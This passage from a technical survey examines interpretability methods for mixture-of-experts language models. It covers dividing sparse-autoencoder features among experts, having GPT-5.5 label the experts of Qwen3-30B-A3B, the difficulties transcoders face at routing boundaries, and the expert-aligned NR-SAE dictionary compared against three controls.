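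The small overlaps add less evidence than they seem to. At layer 30, a feature has on average about 1.1 dominating experts out of 128. The average expert therefore dominates about 9,200 features, and the average pair shares only about 35 of them, an overlap of roughly 0.002. The measured mean of 0.0016 is close to this, so it mostly reflects the fact that few features have more than one dominating expert. The same applies to the finding that, on average, between 46 and 59 percent of an expert's dominant set belongs to no other expert.

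The arithmetic doesn't explain how unevenly the overlap is spread. The median overlap is less than a tenth of the mean, and the 10 percent of pairs with the most overlap account for about 80 percent of all shared features. Some experts evidently handle related things, and one has to read the features to find out what those things are.

### Labeling the experts of layer 30

Zhuo and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 to interpret the dominant sets at layer 30, in three steps.

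1. They sampled up to 2,000 features from each expert's set. For each feature, GPT-5.5 received the five passages that activated it most strongly, five random passages that activated it, and the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It wrote a short description, or answered that the feature was uninterpretable.
2. They counted the words in each expert's descriptions. GPT-5.5 received the most frequent words, without the descriptions themselves, and named the expert in at most nine words.
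3. GPT-5.5 received all 128 names at once and sorted the experts into groups. The prompt asked for between six and 13 groups but didn't suggest any subjects.

The result was eleven domains of very different sizes. Computing has 28 experts, text form has 21, mathematics and reasoning has 20, and applied science has 18. The other seven have four to eight each: language, culture and recreation, entities and identifiers, safety and advice, commerce, society and law, and time and place. Text form covers things like punctuation, document structure and garbled characters. Text form, language, and entities and identifiers together have 36 experts. These experts don't correspond to any subject area, so a count over subject-labeled texts would have scattered them among unrelated categories.

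Within a domain, experts tend to have narrower roles. Expert 50 writes features for Java and Android programming, and expert 57 writes features for front-end web code. To test how well these themes fit, GPT-5.5 judged whether each description in an expert's sample matched that expert's theme. It also judged 2,000 descriptions from the other 127 experts as a baseline.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its own descriptions | Share of other experts' descriptions |
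|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These differences are large, and a judge too ready to say yes would have raised the figures in both columns. The differences are strong evidence that these four experts specialize, but the researchers give no such figures for the other 124. Some of those have much less coherent labels, such as "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" (expert 111) and "mechanical engineering specifications and botanical morphology" (expert 62). Such combinations fit the opposing view of Lasy and colleagues that an expert typically serves several unrelated topics. The domain assignments don't show these combinations because the prompt told GPT-5.5 to assign an expert with several themes to the domain of the theme that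 made up most of its label.

Expert 72, which combines coding algorithms with physical fitness, shows what the method adds to counting tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues listed the tokens the router sent to it, the top ones were words like "the" and "and". Even after they removed the most common words and gave more weight to distinctive ones, the list barely showed the expert's role in algorithms. One of the expert's features activates only on the "<=" sign in the loop condition of a binary search. A list of tokens would include the sign without showing why it mattered, but the feature's description mentions binary search.

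The labels also help explain the uneven overlap, which is on average about five times as high within domains as between them. Experts 83 and 105, for instance, both handle punctuation. About 13 percent of all pairs of experts belong to the same domain, but this falls to 5.5 percent among pairs with no features in common and rises to 95 percent among the 20 pairs with an overlap above 0.05. The only pair from different domains among those 20 is an expert on algebraic expressions and one on chemical notation, which both involve symbols.

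This partly confirms the labels, because the overlaps come from the shares alone and GPT-5.5 didn't see them. The labels and overlaps aren't fully independent, since experts that share features will have similar word lists. But even among the 20 most similar pairs, shared features make up a median of only about 12 percent of either set, so they probably aren't the main source of the similarity.

The individual descriptions are more open to doubt. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training a model to describe features, gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written to match this label didn't activate the feature, which actually responded to Dart, a programming language. An error like this would leave an expert in the right domain but could give it the wrong specialty. In an error analysis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own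 Computations* (2025), poor automatic labels caused 43.5 percent of the apparent mistakes of a model trained to describe features, and errors by the judging model caused another 11 percent. Both labeling and judging can therefore fail, though these percentages aren't general error rates for labels.

Zhuo and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write the descriptions, judge their themes, name the experts and group the names. The naming prompt included the statement that dominant sets are nearly disjoint and an instruction to identify what set the expert apart from others, which encourages distinctive names. A more convincing approach would be a blind test in which a person or another model uses an expert's name to predict where that expert's features activate in new text.

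### What depends on the dictionary

The split is exact only for the SAE's input, which its features reconstruct imperfectly. At layer 30, the only layer with labels, the SAE leaves a quarter of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. The dominant sets therefore don't show which experts are responsible for that quarter, which may not resemble the rest.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may split one concept into several features. Splitting can lower the measured overlap between experts, which counts only identical features. If one expert dominates a feature for Java import statements in short files and another dominates a nearly identical feature for long files, their overlap is zero even though both write the same concept. A dictionary with a million features could contain many such near-duplicates. One could check for them by counting two features as shared if their decoder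 vectors point in almost the same direction.

The features an SAE learns also vary from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131K features on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, a dense model. SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30 percent of their features. TopK SAEs, the type that Zhuo and colleagues use, were less consistent than ReLU ones.

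The instability of features across runs may be less serious than it sounds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text.

Each feature counts once in a dominant set, whether it is important or hardly ever active. Consistent routing could also produce a dominating expert without any real preference, most easily for rare surface patterns. The finding that around 60 percent of features have exactly one dominating expert might therefore depend heavily on features that matter little. Weighting each feature by how often or how strongly it activates would reduce this problem. The labels are probably more robust than the counts,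 because each one summarizes up to 2,000 features. If a second SAE trained from different starting weights also showed expert 50 to be a Java specialist, the choice of dictionary would be much less of a concern.

The corpus may affect the domain sizes as well. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that computing and mathematics have so many experts because Qwen3's training data contained a lot of both, but they can't check this because Alibaba hasn't published the proportions. Alternatively, the SAE may have learned many features for mathematics and code because a quarter of its own training text was step-by-step reasoning. More experts would then have such features in their dominant sets.

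### Why other models may differ

The study covers only Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose developers trained it in a way that favors specialization. A load-balancing term can require the router to spread tokens evenly within each small group of texts or only across a whole batch. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that most open-source training frameworks used small groups. Small groups can create pressure to spread each subject over many experts, even when the whole batch is large.

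The researchers, several of them from the Qwen team, trained models with both kinds of balancing. With balancing over small groups, the router selected most experts about equally often on code, mathematics and English literature, and no expert received more than 15 percent of the tokens in any of the three. With balancing over the whole batch, many experts received more than 20 percent of the tokens in mathematical text. Only these models showed clear specialization by subject, and they also performed better.

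Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms that the Qwen3 MoE models use whole-batch balancing to encourage specialization. A model trained with the older balancing method might have dominant sets that are much harder to label. Dividing the dictionary among experts would work just as well on that model, so researchers could use it to compare models that differ only in load balancing. Qwen3 has no shared expert. A shared expert would add a term to the split on every token, and it might dominate many features because it always runs.

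### Removing an expert

Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that removing or editing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates, but they did not remove any experts to test this. Within the same layer, the hypothesis is close to true by construction, because deleting the output of an expert that supplies most of a feature's activation will usually weaken that feature. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the model depends on that contribution, for example whether Qwen3 gets worse at Java without expert 50.

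Experiments that remove experts give reasons to be cautious. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, also studied Qwen3-30B-A3B. At a single layer, they removed one of the experts that the router most often ranks first on words about religion. Compared with removing a matched control expert, this changed the probability of religious words by −0.09 percentage points (confidence interval −0.43 to 0.24). The model may compensate for one missing expert.

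Increasing an expert's influence had a clearer effect. When Athmaram and colleagues raised the router scores of the religion experts in layers 16 to 31, religious words were about seven times as likely as when they raised those of random experts. The probability was still under 1 percent, and the generated text changed little. They chose the experts by routing rather than by contribution, so the experiment doesn't test dominant sets directly, but it shows that the identity of an expert can matter even if the model works without it.

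Other models show similar redundancy. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed seven of the eight active experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. This raised the model's average loss by less than 0.083 nats at the layers they tested among the first ten, compared with 0.431 at the last layer. In OLMoE and two other MoE models, they also found that averages over a corpus, such as how often the router selects an expert, didn't reliably predict which experts mattered on a given token. Dominance measures contributions, but it is also an average over a corpus, so its predictions need the same kind of test.

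Removing experts in groups would make it harder for the model to compensate. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) disabled six groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a large MoE model from Cohere, choosing each group because the router favored it for one language or type of task. Disabling a group had a measurable effect in five of the six cases, but only the Arabic group passed their strictest test, which required the damage to be much greater in the group's own area than in the others.

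Other results are more encouraging. In a different MoE model, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, disabled an expert that was active in medical contexts. This lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent.

A similar test of dominant sets should be feasible. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes disabling selected experts in a later version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and comparing the effect with that of disabling random sets of the same size. One could disable expert 50, alone and then together with the other experts that dominate Java features, and measure the loss on Java, front-end code and ordinary prose. If the labels are right, the loss should rise most on Java, and by more than it does when one disables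 random experts with similar routing weights.

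## Replacing a whole routed layer with one transcoder

Splitting a feature's activation by expert shows which experts contributed to it, but not what in the layer's input caused those contributions. A transcoder addresses this because its features link the layer's input to its output.

Dunefsky and colleagues use such features to trace circuits, the chains of features behind a particular behavior. They start from one feature in a late layer, calculate how much each feature in earlier layers contributed to its activation, and keep the few that contributed most. They repeat this for each feature they kept and merge the resulting paths into one diagram. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues also train transcoders as more interpretable replacements for a model's feed-forward layers.

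Tracing a path through an original MoE layer requires following both the router and the neurons of each selected expert, and the selected experts can change with each token. With one transcoder per layer, the connection between two features is again a single dot product, and the router no longer appears in the diagram. But the router still affects the original layer's output, and the transcoder has to reproduce that effect without a router of its own.

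### The jump at a routing boundary

Suppose experts a and b tie for the last place among the selected experts. Their scores are equal, so whichever one the layer selects gets the same routing weight g, and the other weights stay the same too. When a replaces b, the output therefore jumps by

g(E_a(x) − E_b(x))

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, worked out where these jumps occur. Router scores are linear in x, so the inputs at which experts a and b tie lie on a flat surface. Three experts tie only where such surfaces meet. Within a large ball of radius R, the share of space within distance ε of a two-way tie is proportional to ε/R, while for a three-way tie it is proportional to (ε/R)². Real activations don't fill a ball evenly, so this doesn't show how often a trained model comes close to a tie,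 but it does suggest that swaps of a single expert are the main case to worry about.

A transcoder's activation function determines whether its output can jump. *ReMoE* (2024), a paper on smoother routing, contrasts TopK, which has a jump at the k-th largest value, with ReLU, which is continuous. The same contrast applies to transcoders, so a ReLU transcoder must make errors near a routing boundary, where the routed layer's output jumps.

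This example uses invented numbers for the layer's output along one direction of the residual stream. The layer selects either expert a or expert b, with a routing weight of 0.1, and the other selected experts contribute 4. Expert a writes 20 and expert b writes −10, so the output is 4 + 2 = 6 with a and 4 − 1 = 3 with b. The variable t is b's router score minus a's, so the layer switches from a to b as t rises past 0. The example ignores any other effects of t.

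| t | Layer | ReLU transcoder | TopK transcoder that swaps at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.01 | 6 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The ReLU transcoder in the table goes down from 6 to 3 between t = −0.05 and t = 0.05. No continuous function can do better than an error of 1.5, half the jump, on both sides right at the boundary. It can confine the error to a narrower band, but only with a steeper slope. The ramp in the table already takes two features:

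6 − 30 ReLU(t + 0.05) + 30 ReLU(t − 0.05)

At t = 1 these features contribute −31.5 and +28.5, for a net change of −3. Both are active whenever b is well ahead of a, and each is hard to interpret without the other.

A TopK transcoder's output can jump when two of its features tie for the last place in the sparsity budget. If they tie with activation z, the jump is z times the difference between their decoders. To reproduce the router's swap, this jump must match the layer's jump in size and direction and happen at the same inputs. The transcoder's design doesn't link the ranking of its features to the router's scores, so training has to find the match, and a layer with 256 experts has 32,640 pairs that could swap. The transcoder in the table swaps after the router does, and between the two swaps its error is the full jump of 3. A TopK transcoder may also jump where the layer does not. JumpReLU,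 an activation function that keeps a feature at zero until it passes a learned threshold, has similar problems.

The effect on reconstruction is probably modest. Zhuo and colleagues' average routing weights for layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B allow a rough estimate if we assume that all experts' outputs are equally long and perpendicular to each other. Under these assumptions, swapping the eighth expert would move the layer's output by a little over a quarter of its length, and a continuous transcoder would have a squared error at the boundary of at least about 2 percent of the output's squared length.

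A good fit could therefore hide the jumps, which matter more for predicting the effect of a change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*. They replaced one active expert in each of two or three layers and measured how the model's preference between two answers changed. They also predicted the change from derivatives, taken at five points between the old expert's output and the new one's. On Qwen3.6, the average prediction error was 0.0553 logits (the raw scores behind a model's choice of token). When they stopped later layers from switching experts, the error fell to 0.00025, although the effects kept 91 percent of their size. Gemma showed the same pattern, and using 20 points instead of five barely helped in either model.

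Almost all of the error came from later layers switching experts. Adding an estimate of those switches reduced the error by 60 to 63 percent on Qwen3.6 and by 22 to 47 percent on Gemma, depending on the set of questions. A circuit built from smooth transcoder features could miss these switches, as the derivatives do, because it has no term for a switch unless some features happen to represent one. But Xu and colleagues did not test transcoders, and replacing whole experts may cause more switches than making a small change to one feature.

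### Neuron features in dense models

Another worry is that a transcoder may spend much of its capacity relearning the layer's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) investigate this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by looking for neuron features, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron.

A neuron's decoder is its column of W_down, but its encoder takes some working out, because the neuron has two input directions, w_gate and w_up. Write p = w_gate · x and q = w_up · x. When p is large, Swish(p) is close to p, so the neuron's value is roughly pq. The direction in x that changes this value fastest is then

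q w_gate + p w_up

If p and q have similar magnitudes, this vector points along w_up + w_gate when q is positive and along w_up − w_gate when q is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive values and one for negative values, each with its own encoder.

A feature is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold to those of the same neuron. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the width of Gemma 3 4B, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such close matches don't arise by chance.

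The researchers examined 13 public transcoders for dense Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the second half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up between 4 and 31 percent of the dictionary but between 14 and 59 percent of the features active on a token. In seven of the 13, they made up more than half of the active features. In most models, they were less common among active features in the first half of the layers.

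Neuron features also tend to reappear when one retrains a transcoder from different random weights. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, two TopK transcoders with 32K features each shared about 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Two with a million features each shared 22,000, of which 10,500 were neuron features. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features.

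The result is much weaker for JumpReLU. With 262K features, about 67,000 reappeared in the second run, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 80 percent of the stable features were not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. Their conclusion that neuron features are the main stable part of a transcoder seems to hold only for TopK.

A third test compares derivatives. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of each output number with respect to each input number, so it describes how the layer responds to a small change. For a transcoder with ReLU or JumpReLU features, it is a sum over the active features:

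J = Σ d_i e_iᵀ

where e_i is a feature's encoder and d_i its decoder. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to that of the real layer. The neuron features alone reached the same figure, and all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In an MoE layer, even a perfect match would leave out the jumps, because the Jacobian describes the layer's response only as long as the experts stay the same.

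One experiment suggests that transcoder features can matter even when their decoders don't closely align with known neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found 87 transcoder features involved in addition, 63 of them with decoders closely aligned with known addition neurons. Removing those 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 percent, while removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The paper treats the 24 as artifacts of training, but removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent, so the 24 seem to contribute to accuracy once the others are gone.

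### The transcoder for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. These appear to be the only published transcoders for the output of a whole MoE layer. There seem to be none for Mixtral, OLMoE or gpt-oss. Neuronpedia lists only residual-stream SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, and the public circuit-tracing tools it describes were built around dense models. The most similar transcoder, from Bistras and Johnson's *The Router Already Knows* (2026), is split by expert, and they have not tested whether it can replace the whole layer.

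The Qwen3.5 layer has 131,584 neurons, including the shared expert's 512. The paper gives 262,144 features as typical for a model of this size, which is almost two per neuron. A perfect transcoder could then copy every neuron, using one feature for its positive values and one for its negative, so there would be little point in training it.

To see whether this happens, the researchers trained TopK transcoders with 32 active features, some from random weights and others with neuron initialization. Neuron initialization starts each encoder near the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron and each decoder at zero. They counted matches with a threshold of 0.7.

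| | Random initialization | Neuron initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Features that match a neuron | 15.8% | 30.7% |
| Neurons with a matching feature | 25.6% | 44.0% |

Neither transcoder came close to copying the whole layer. The improvement from neuron initialization partly reflects the starting point rather than what training found, because encoders in TopK transcoders often stay close to where they start. The decoders, by contrast, had to move toward the neurons during training, and many did not.

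Part of the shortfall is unrelated to routing. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary gated feed-forward network to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. With the same design and number of neurons as the original layer, the network reproduced only 72.6 percent of the original neurons. With half as many neurons it reproduced 28.2 percent, and with an eighth as many, 0.9 percent.

The MoE layer probably adds its own difficulties. With balanced routing, each expert in Qwen3.5 runs on one token in 32, so a transcoder gets few examples of each neuron being active. Consistent with this, how often a feature activates predicted fairly well which neurons the randomly initialized transcoder had learned (an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

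The router also makes a neuron harder to copy with a single feature. Suppose a feature's encoder matches the encoder of a neuron in expert 40. On a token where the router doesn't select expert 40, the neuron contributes nothing, but the feature can still activate. Training could reduce this error by mixing expert 40's row of the router matrix into the feature's encoder. That would lower the encoder's similarity to the neuron, perhaps to below 0.7, so the count could miss features that copy a neuron together with its routing. One could check for such features by comparing their encoders with combinations of the neuron's encoder and the router row.

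A low count of matching neurons also doesn't necessarily mean a poor fit. The smallest imitation network explained about 85 percent of the variance in the Gemma layer's output while reproducing almost none of its neurons. The most direct test of a replacement is to put the transcoder in place of the layer and measure how much worse the model predicts text, as Dunefsky and colleagues did with dense models. The published results for Qwen3.5 cover only the match with neurons.

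### How wide a transcoder needs to be

From these results, Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that a transcoder is not worth training if it has fewer than four features per neuron in the layer, which they say in practice means not using transcoders for MoE models at all. A transcoder with two features per neuron either copies the layer and has no room for anything else, or copies it badly, so one might as well use the neurons directly. Herbst and colleagues also argue for doing without a trained dictionary, but they interpret whole experts.

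With four features per neuron, a transcoder for the Qwen3.5 layer would have 526,336 features. Its encoder and decoder would have about 2.2 billion weights, compared with 0.8 billion in the experts it replaces. Transcoders for all 40 layers would have about 86 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself.

That takes a lot of compute for a whole model but is feasible for a few layers. Zhuo and colleagues' SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B have about a million features each, more than ten per neuron, so someone could train a transcoder of that size. It is less clear that the extra width would help. In the dense Gemma layer, most of the features added by widening a TopK transcoder did not reappear in a second run.

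The recommendation also goes well beyond the evidence from MoE models, which comes from one layer of one model. Layer 26 is about two thirds of the way through Qwen3.5, a depth where neuron features are usually common in dense models. A transcoder on an early layer might find more features that the neurons don't already provide. Longer training might also help, because each expert runs so rarely.

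Most of the features in the Qwen3.5 transcoders did not match any neuron. Some may be noise, but others could combine neurons from several experts into one concept, which is the main reason to train a dictionary on the whole layer. In Gemma 3 4B, a dense model, the color red is represented by several neurons that also respond to unrelated words, such as "transparent". A transcoder learned features that activate strongly only on "red", and a combination of four neurons nearly reproduced each feature's decoder. Nobody has reported looking for such combinations across experts.

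The best evidence that transcoders can improve on neurons comes from a test on word pairs such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the single transcoder feature or neuron that best detected the pair. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair in 75.6 percent of cases for transcoder features and in none for neurons.

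The advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen3-4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder, the type used for the MoE layer, reached only 2.6 percent. A Matryoshka transcoder, which is trained to predict the output from smaller subsets of its features as well as from all of them, reached 21.7 percent. Neurons in the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B reached 20.1 percent without a dictionary, so a transcoder may add less in an MoE model than in a dense one.

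## One small dictionary for each expert

A transcoder for a whole MoE layer has to learn from examples where the router switches between experts. For each token, the router selects a few experts out of many, much as a dictionary selects a few features out of many. A dictionary applied to the layer's summed output has no record of which experts ran, although anyone who runs the model can record the router's choices. Bistras and Johnson argue that a dictionary should use these choices, and they let the selected experts determine which features are available.

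In the resulting expert-aligned dictionary, each feature belongs to exactly one expert, so its activation doesn't have to be divided among experts afterwards. But this one-to-one assignment is built into the design, so it isn't evidence that the experts have no concepts in common.

### How NR-SAE works

Bistras and Johnson trained their design, NR-SAE, on layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 30 layers and routes each token to eight of 128 experts. NR-SAE gives each routed expert its own bank of 512 features and gives the shared expert none.

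1. The model's router selects eight experts as usual. Training the dictionary never changes the router.
2. NR-SAE opens the eight matching banks and ignores the other 120, so 4,096 of its 65,536 features are candidates.
3. In each open bank, ReLU and TopK keep at most four of the 512 features active, so a token has at most 32 active features.
4. Each bank's decoder turns its active features into an approximation of its own expert's output.

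Leaving out a fixed average that is the same for all banks, the bank for expert j computes

ŷ_j = D_j TopK₄(ReLU(A_j u + b_j))

where A_j is the bank's encoder, b_j its bias and D_j its decoder. There are two versions, with different inputs u. In the SAE version, u is the expert's output E_j(x), which the bank has to reconstruct. In the transcoder version, u is the experts' common input x. All eight open banks then receive the same vector, and each has to predict a different expert's output from it.

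Training minimizes

L = Σ ‖g_j (E_j(x) − ŷ_j)‖² / Σ ‖g_j (E_j(x) − ȳ)‖²

where both sums run over the tokens in a batch and their selected experts, and ȳ is the average expert output. The routing weight g_j appears only in this loss. Because it is squared, an error in the output of an expert with a weight of 0.2 counts four times as much as the same error at a weight of 0.1.

The score, which Bistras and Johnson call component explained variance, is one minus this ratio on the evaluation text. It is calculated for each expert's output separately, before the layer adds the outputs together, so it isn't comparable with the explained variance of a dictionary on the summed output.

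NR-SAE is small for a dictionary. Its encoders and decoders have about 369 million weights, roughly half as many as the layer's routed experts have. Each bank has only 512 features for an expert with 704 neurons, far fewer than the four features per neuron that Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend.

### Three controls

A high score alone wouldn't show that following the router helps. A dictionary may also score well because it stores many features, because it has few candidates to choose from on each token, or because any split into parts helps. Bistras and Johnson therefore trained three alternatives with the same sparsity budget and loss as NR-SAE.

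| Dictionary | What selects a bank | Banks × features | Total features | Candidates per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | The expert | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Wide rank banks | Routing rank | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Narrow rank banks | Routing rank | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Shuffled banks | The expert, reshuffled for each sequence of text | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 |

An expert's routing rank is its position among the selected experts, ordered by routing weight. One bank handles the output of whichever expert ranks first, another handles the output of whichever ranks second, and so on.

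The wide rank banks have as many weights as NR-SAE, so the number of weights can't explain a lead over them. The narrow rank banks have as many candidates per token as NR-SAE, so the number of candidates can't explain a lead over them. The shuffled banks have the same structure as NR-SAE, but experts are randomly reassigned to banks for each sequence of text. Eight different banks still open on each token, but no bank stays matched to any expert. If NR-SAE beats the shuffled banks, the structure alone can't be the reason.

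### Scores after ten million tokens

Bistras and Johnson trained each dictionary from three random seeds on ten million tokens of C4, a collection of English web text. They scored all the dictionaries on the same 250,000 tokens from another part of C4. The table gives the average over seeds, with 95 percent confidence intervals for NR-SAE's lead in brackets.

| Dictionary | SAE score | Transcoder score | NR-SAE's lead (SAE) | NR-SAE's lead (transcoder) |
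|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 0.518 | 0.432 | | |
| Wide rank banks | 0.481 | 0.347 | 0.038 (0.035 to 0.040) | 0.085 (0.082 to 0.088) |
| Narrow rank banks | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.061 (0.059 to 0.062) | 0.060 (0.058 to 0.062) |
| Shuffled banks | 0.387 | 0.118 | 0.131 (0.127 to 0.135) | 0.313 (0.308 to 0.320) |

NR-SAE won every comparison. Its worst seed beat the best seed of every control, here and at the earlier measurements after two and five million tokens. Because there were only three seeds, the intervals mostly reflect differences between the evaluation texts.

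The largest lead, 0.313 over the shuffled transcoder, is the least informative. A shuffled bank's input doesn't identify the expert whose output it should predict, so the bank can do no better than predict an average of the eight outputs. If those outputs were perpendicular and equally long, with equal routing weights, a perfect average would explain one eighth of the variance, or 0.125. The shuffled transcoder scored 0.118. Unequal weights would raise the ceiling, but the comparison still mostly shows that a bank can't predict an expert's output well without information about which expert produced it. In the SAE version, each bank receives the expert's output as its input, and the lead is much smaller.

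The shuffled banks also had too little data. Like the narrow rank banks, each one has 512 features for the outputs of all 128 experts, but it trained on only about 625,000 expert outputs, compared with ten million for each narrow rank bank. This probably accounts for much of the difference between their SAE scores (0.387 for the shuffled banks and 0.458 for the narrow rank banks). Each bank in NR-SAE also trained on only about 625,000 outputs, so NR-SAE beat the narrow rank banks with much less data per bank.

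The most important comparison is with the wide rank banks, which have as many weights as NR-SAE, but there are two reasons to think this control is too weak. First, the wide banks did worse than the narrow ones in the transcoder version. A wide bank could match a narrow one by leaving its extra features inactive, so training seems to have left the wide banks well below their best possible performance. Second, all the dictionaries used the same settings, and Bistras and Johnson accept that the wide banks might improve with their own settings or more training.

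The other reason is the division by rank. An expert that ranks first on one token may rank fifth on another, so several rank banks must separately learn features for the same expert. If experts had no features in common, each wide bank would have only 64 features per expert, compared with 512 in NR-SAE. A single pool of 65,536 features, used for every expert at every rank, would avoid this duplication and make a stronger control, but Bistras and Johnson did not train one.

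However, the wide banks showed no sign of catching up with NR-SAE. In the SAE version, NR-SAE's lead was 0.028 after two million tokens, 0.037 after five million and 0.038 after ten million. In the transcoder version, it stayed between 0.082 and 0.086. These measurements come from one short run, in which the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end, so they can't show what would happen in a long one.

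Ten million tokens is very little training. With 32 active features per token, each feature in NR-SAE activates at most about 4,900 times on average, compared with about 98,000 times in the SAEs that Lasy and colleagues trained on OLMoE and about 300,000 in those of Zhuo and colleagues. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a dictionary learns early in training. If following the router helps mainly because the dictionary doesn't have to learn which features go with which expert, the advantage should be greatest at this stage and could shrink later.

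The evaluation may also be biased. Bistras and Johnson had already used the evaluation text to choose the activation rule. They also reused the NR-SAE runs from an earlier experiment and knew the results before they trained the controls. They acknowledge that either could favor NR-SAE, and that retraining it and testing on fresh text would solve the problem.

Training NR-SAE took longer than training the wide rank banks, by 10 to 12 percent in the SAE version and 10 to 16 percent in the transcoder version, even though its encoder evaluates a sixteenth as many candidates. Decoding and updating the weights take as much computation as before, and sending each expert's output to its own bank adds work. Bistras and Johnson didn't time each step, so the cause of the slowdown is uncertain.

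### How much the expert's name gives away

Some of NR-SAE's lead may come from geometry. Each neuron contributes one fixed direction to its expert's output, so the outputs of an expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 704 neurons, lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, out of the model's 2,816. Bistras and Johnson point out that knowing which expert produced an output therefore identifies the subspace, even before the dictionary is trained.

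This could help considerably. On average, only a quarter of the squared length of a random direction lies in a given expert's subspace, so if the experts' subspaces are unrelated, a feature that suits one expert will usually suit another badly. All 512 features in an NR-SAE bank can lie in the right subspace, whereas a rank bank has to cover the subspaces of all 128 experts and then find suitable features for each output.

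How much we can infer from the name depends on the number of neurons per expert and the model's width. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists these dimensions for OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) lists them for Mixtral.

| Model | Neurons per expert | Model width | Largest share of dimensions one expert can use |
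|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 704 | 2,816 | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 768 | 2,048 | 37.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 2,048 | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 2,880 | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14,336 | 4,096 | 100% |

A Mixtral expert has 3.5 neurons for every dimension, so its outputs can point in any direction, and knowing which expert is active doesn't narrow down the possibilities. This makes Mixtral a useful test case. If NR-SAE still beat the controls there, its lead would have to come from what the experts have learned to output. The test would need much wider banks, because 512 features are very few for 14,336 neurons. Mixtral also has few experts and runs two of them on each token, which would complicate the comparison. The gpt-oss-20b model might be easier to start with, because its experts can also produce outputs in any direction and are much closer in size to Gemma's.

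One could also test the effect on Gemma without training anything. Let P be the projection onto the subspace of the expert that produced an output y. Since y lies in that subspace, projecting a control's full reconstruction ŷ can only reduce its error:

‖y − Pŷ‖² = ‖y − ŷ‖² − ‖ŷ − Pŷ‖²

This would give the wide rank banks the geometric information they lack. If their score rose from 0.481 to almost 0.518, the subspace would explain most of NR-SAE's lead. A small rise would be less conclusive, because banks trained with this information might have learned better features.

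The table gives upper limits on the advantage, which could be smaller if experts use only some of the dimensions available to them or if their subspaces overlap. *SD-MoE* (2026) found that the dominant directions in different experts' weights are closely aligned in Qwen and DeepSeek models. If the same is true of Gemma and most of the variance lies along those shared directions, naming the expert reveals less than the 25 percent figure suggests.

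Knowing the expert might also help the transcoder version by narrowing the range of possible inputs, but the evidence for this is weak. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared the subspaces of the inputs that different experts receive in six MoE models, and found that the differences between experts were about as large as the variation within a single expert.

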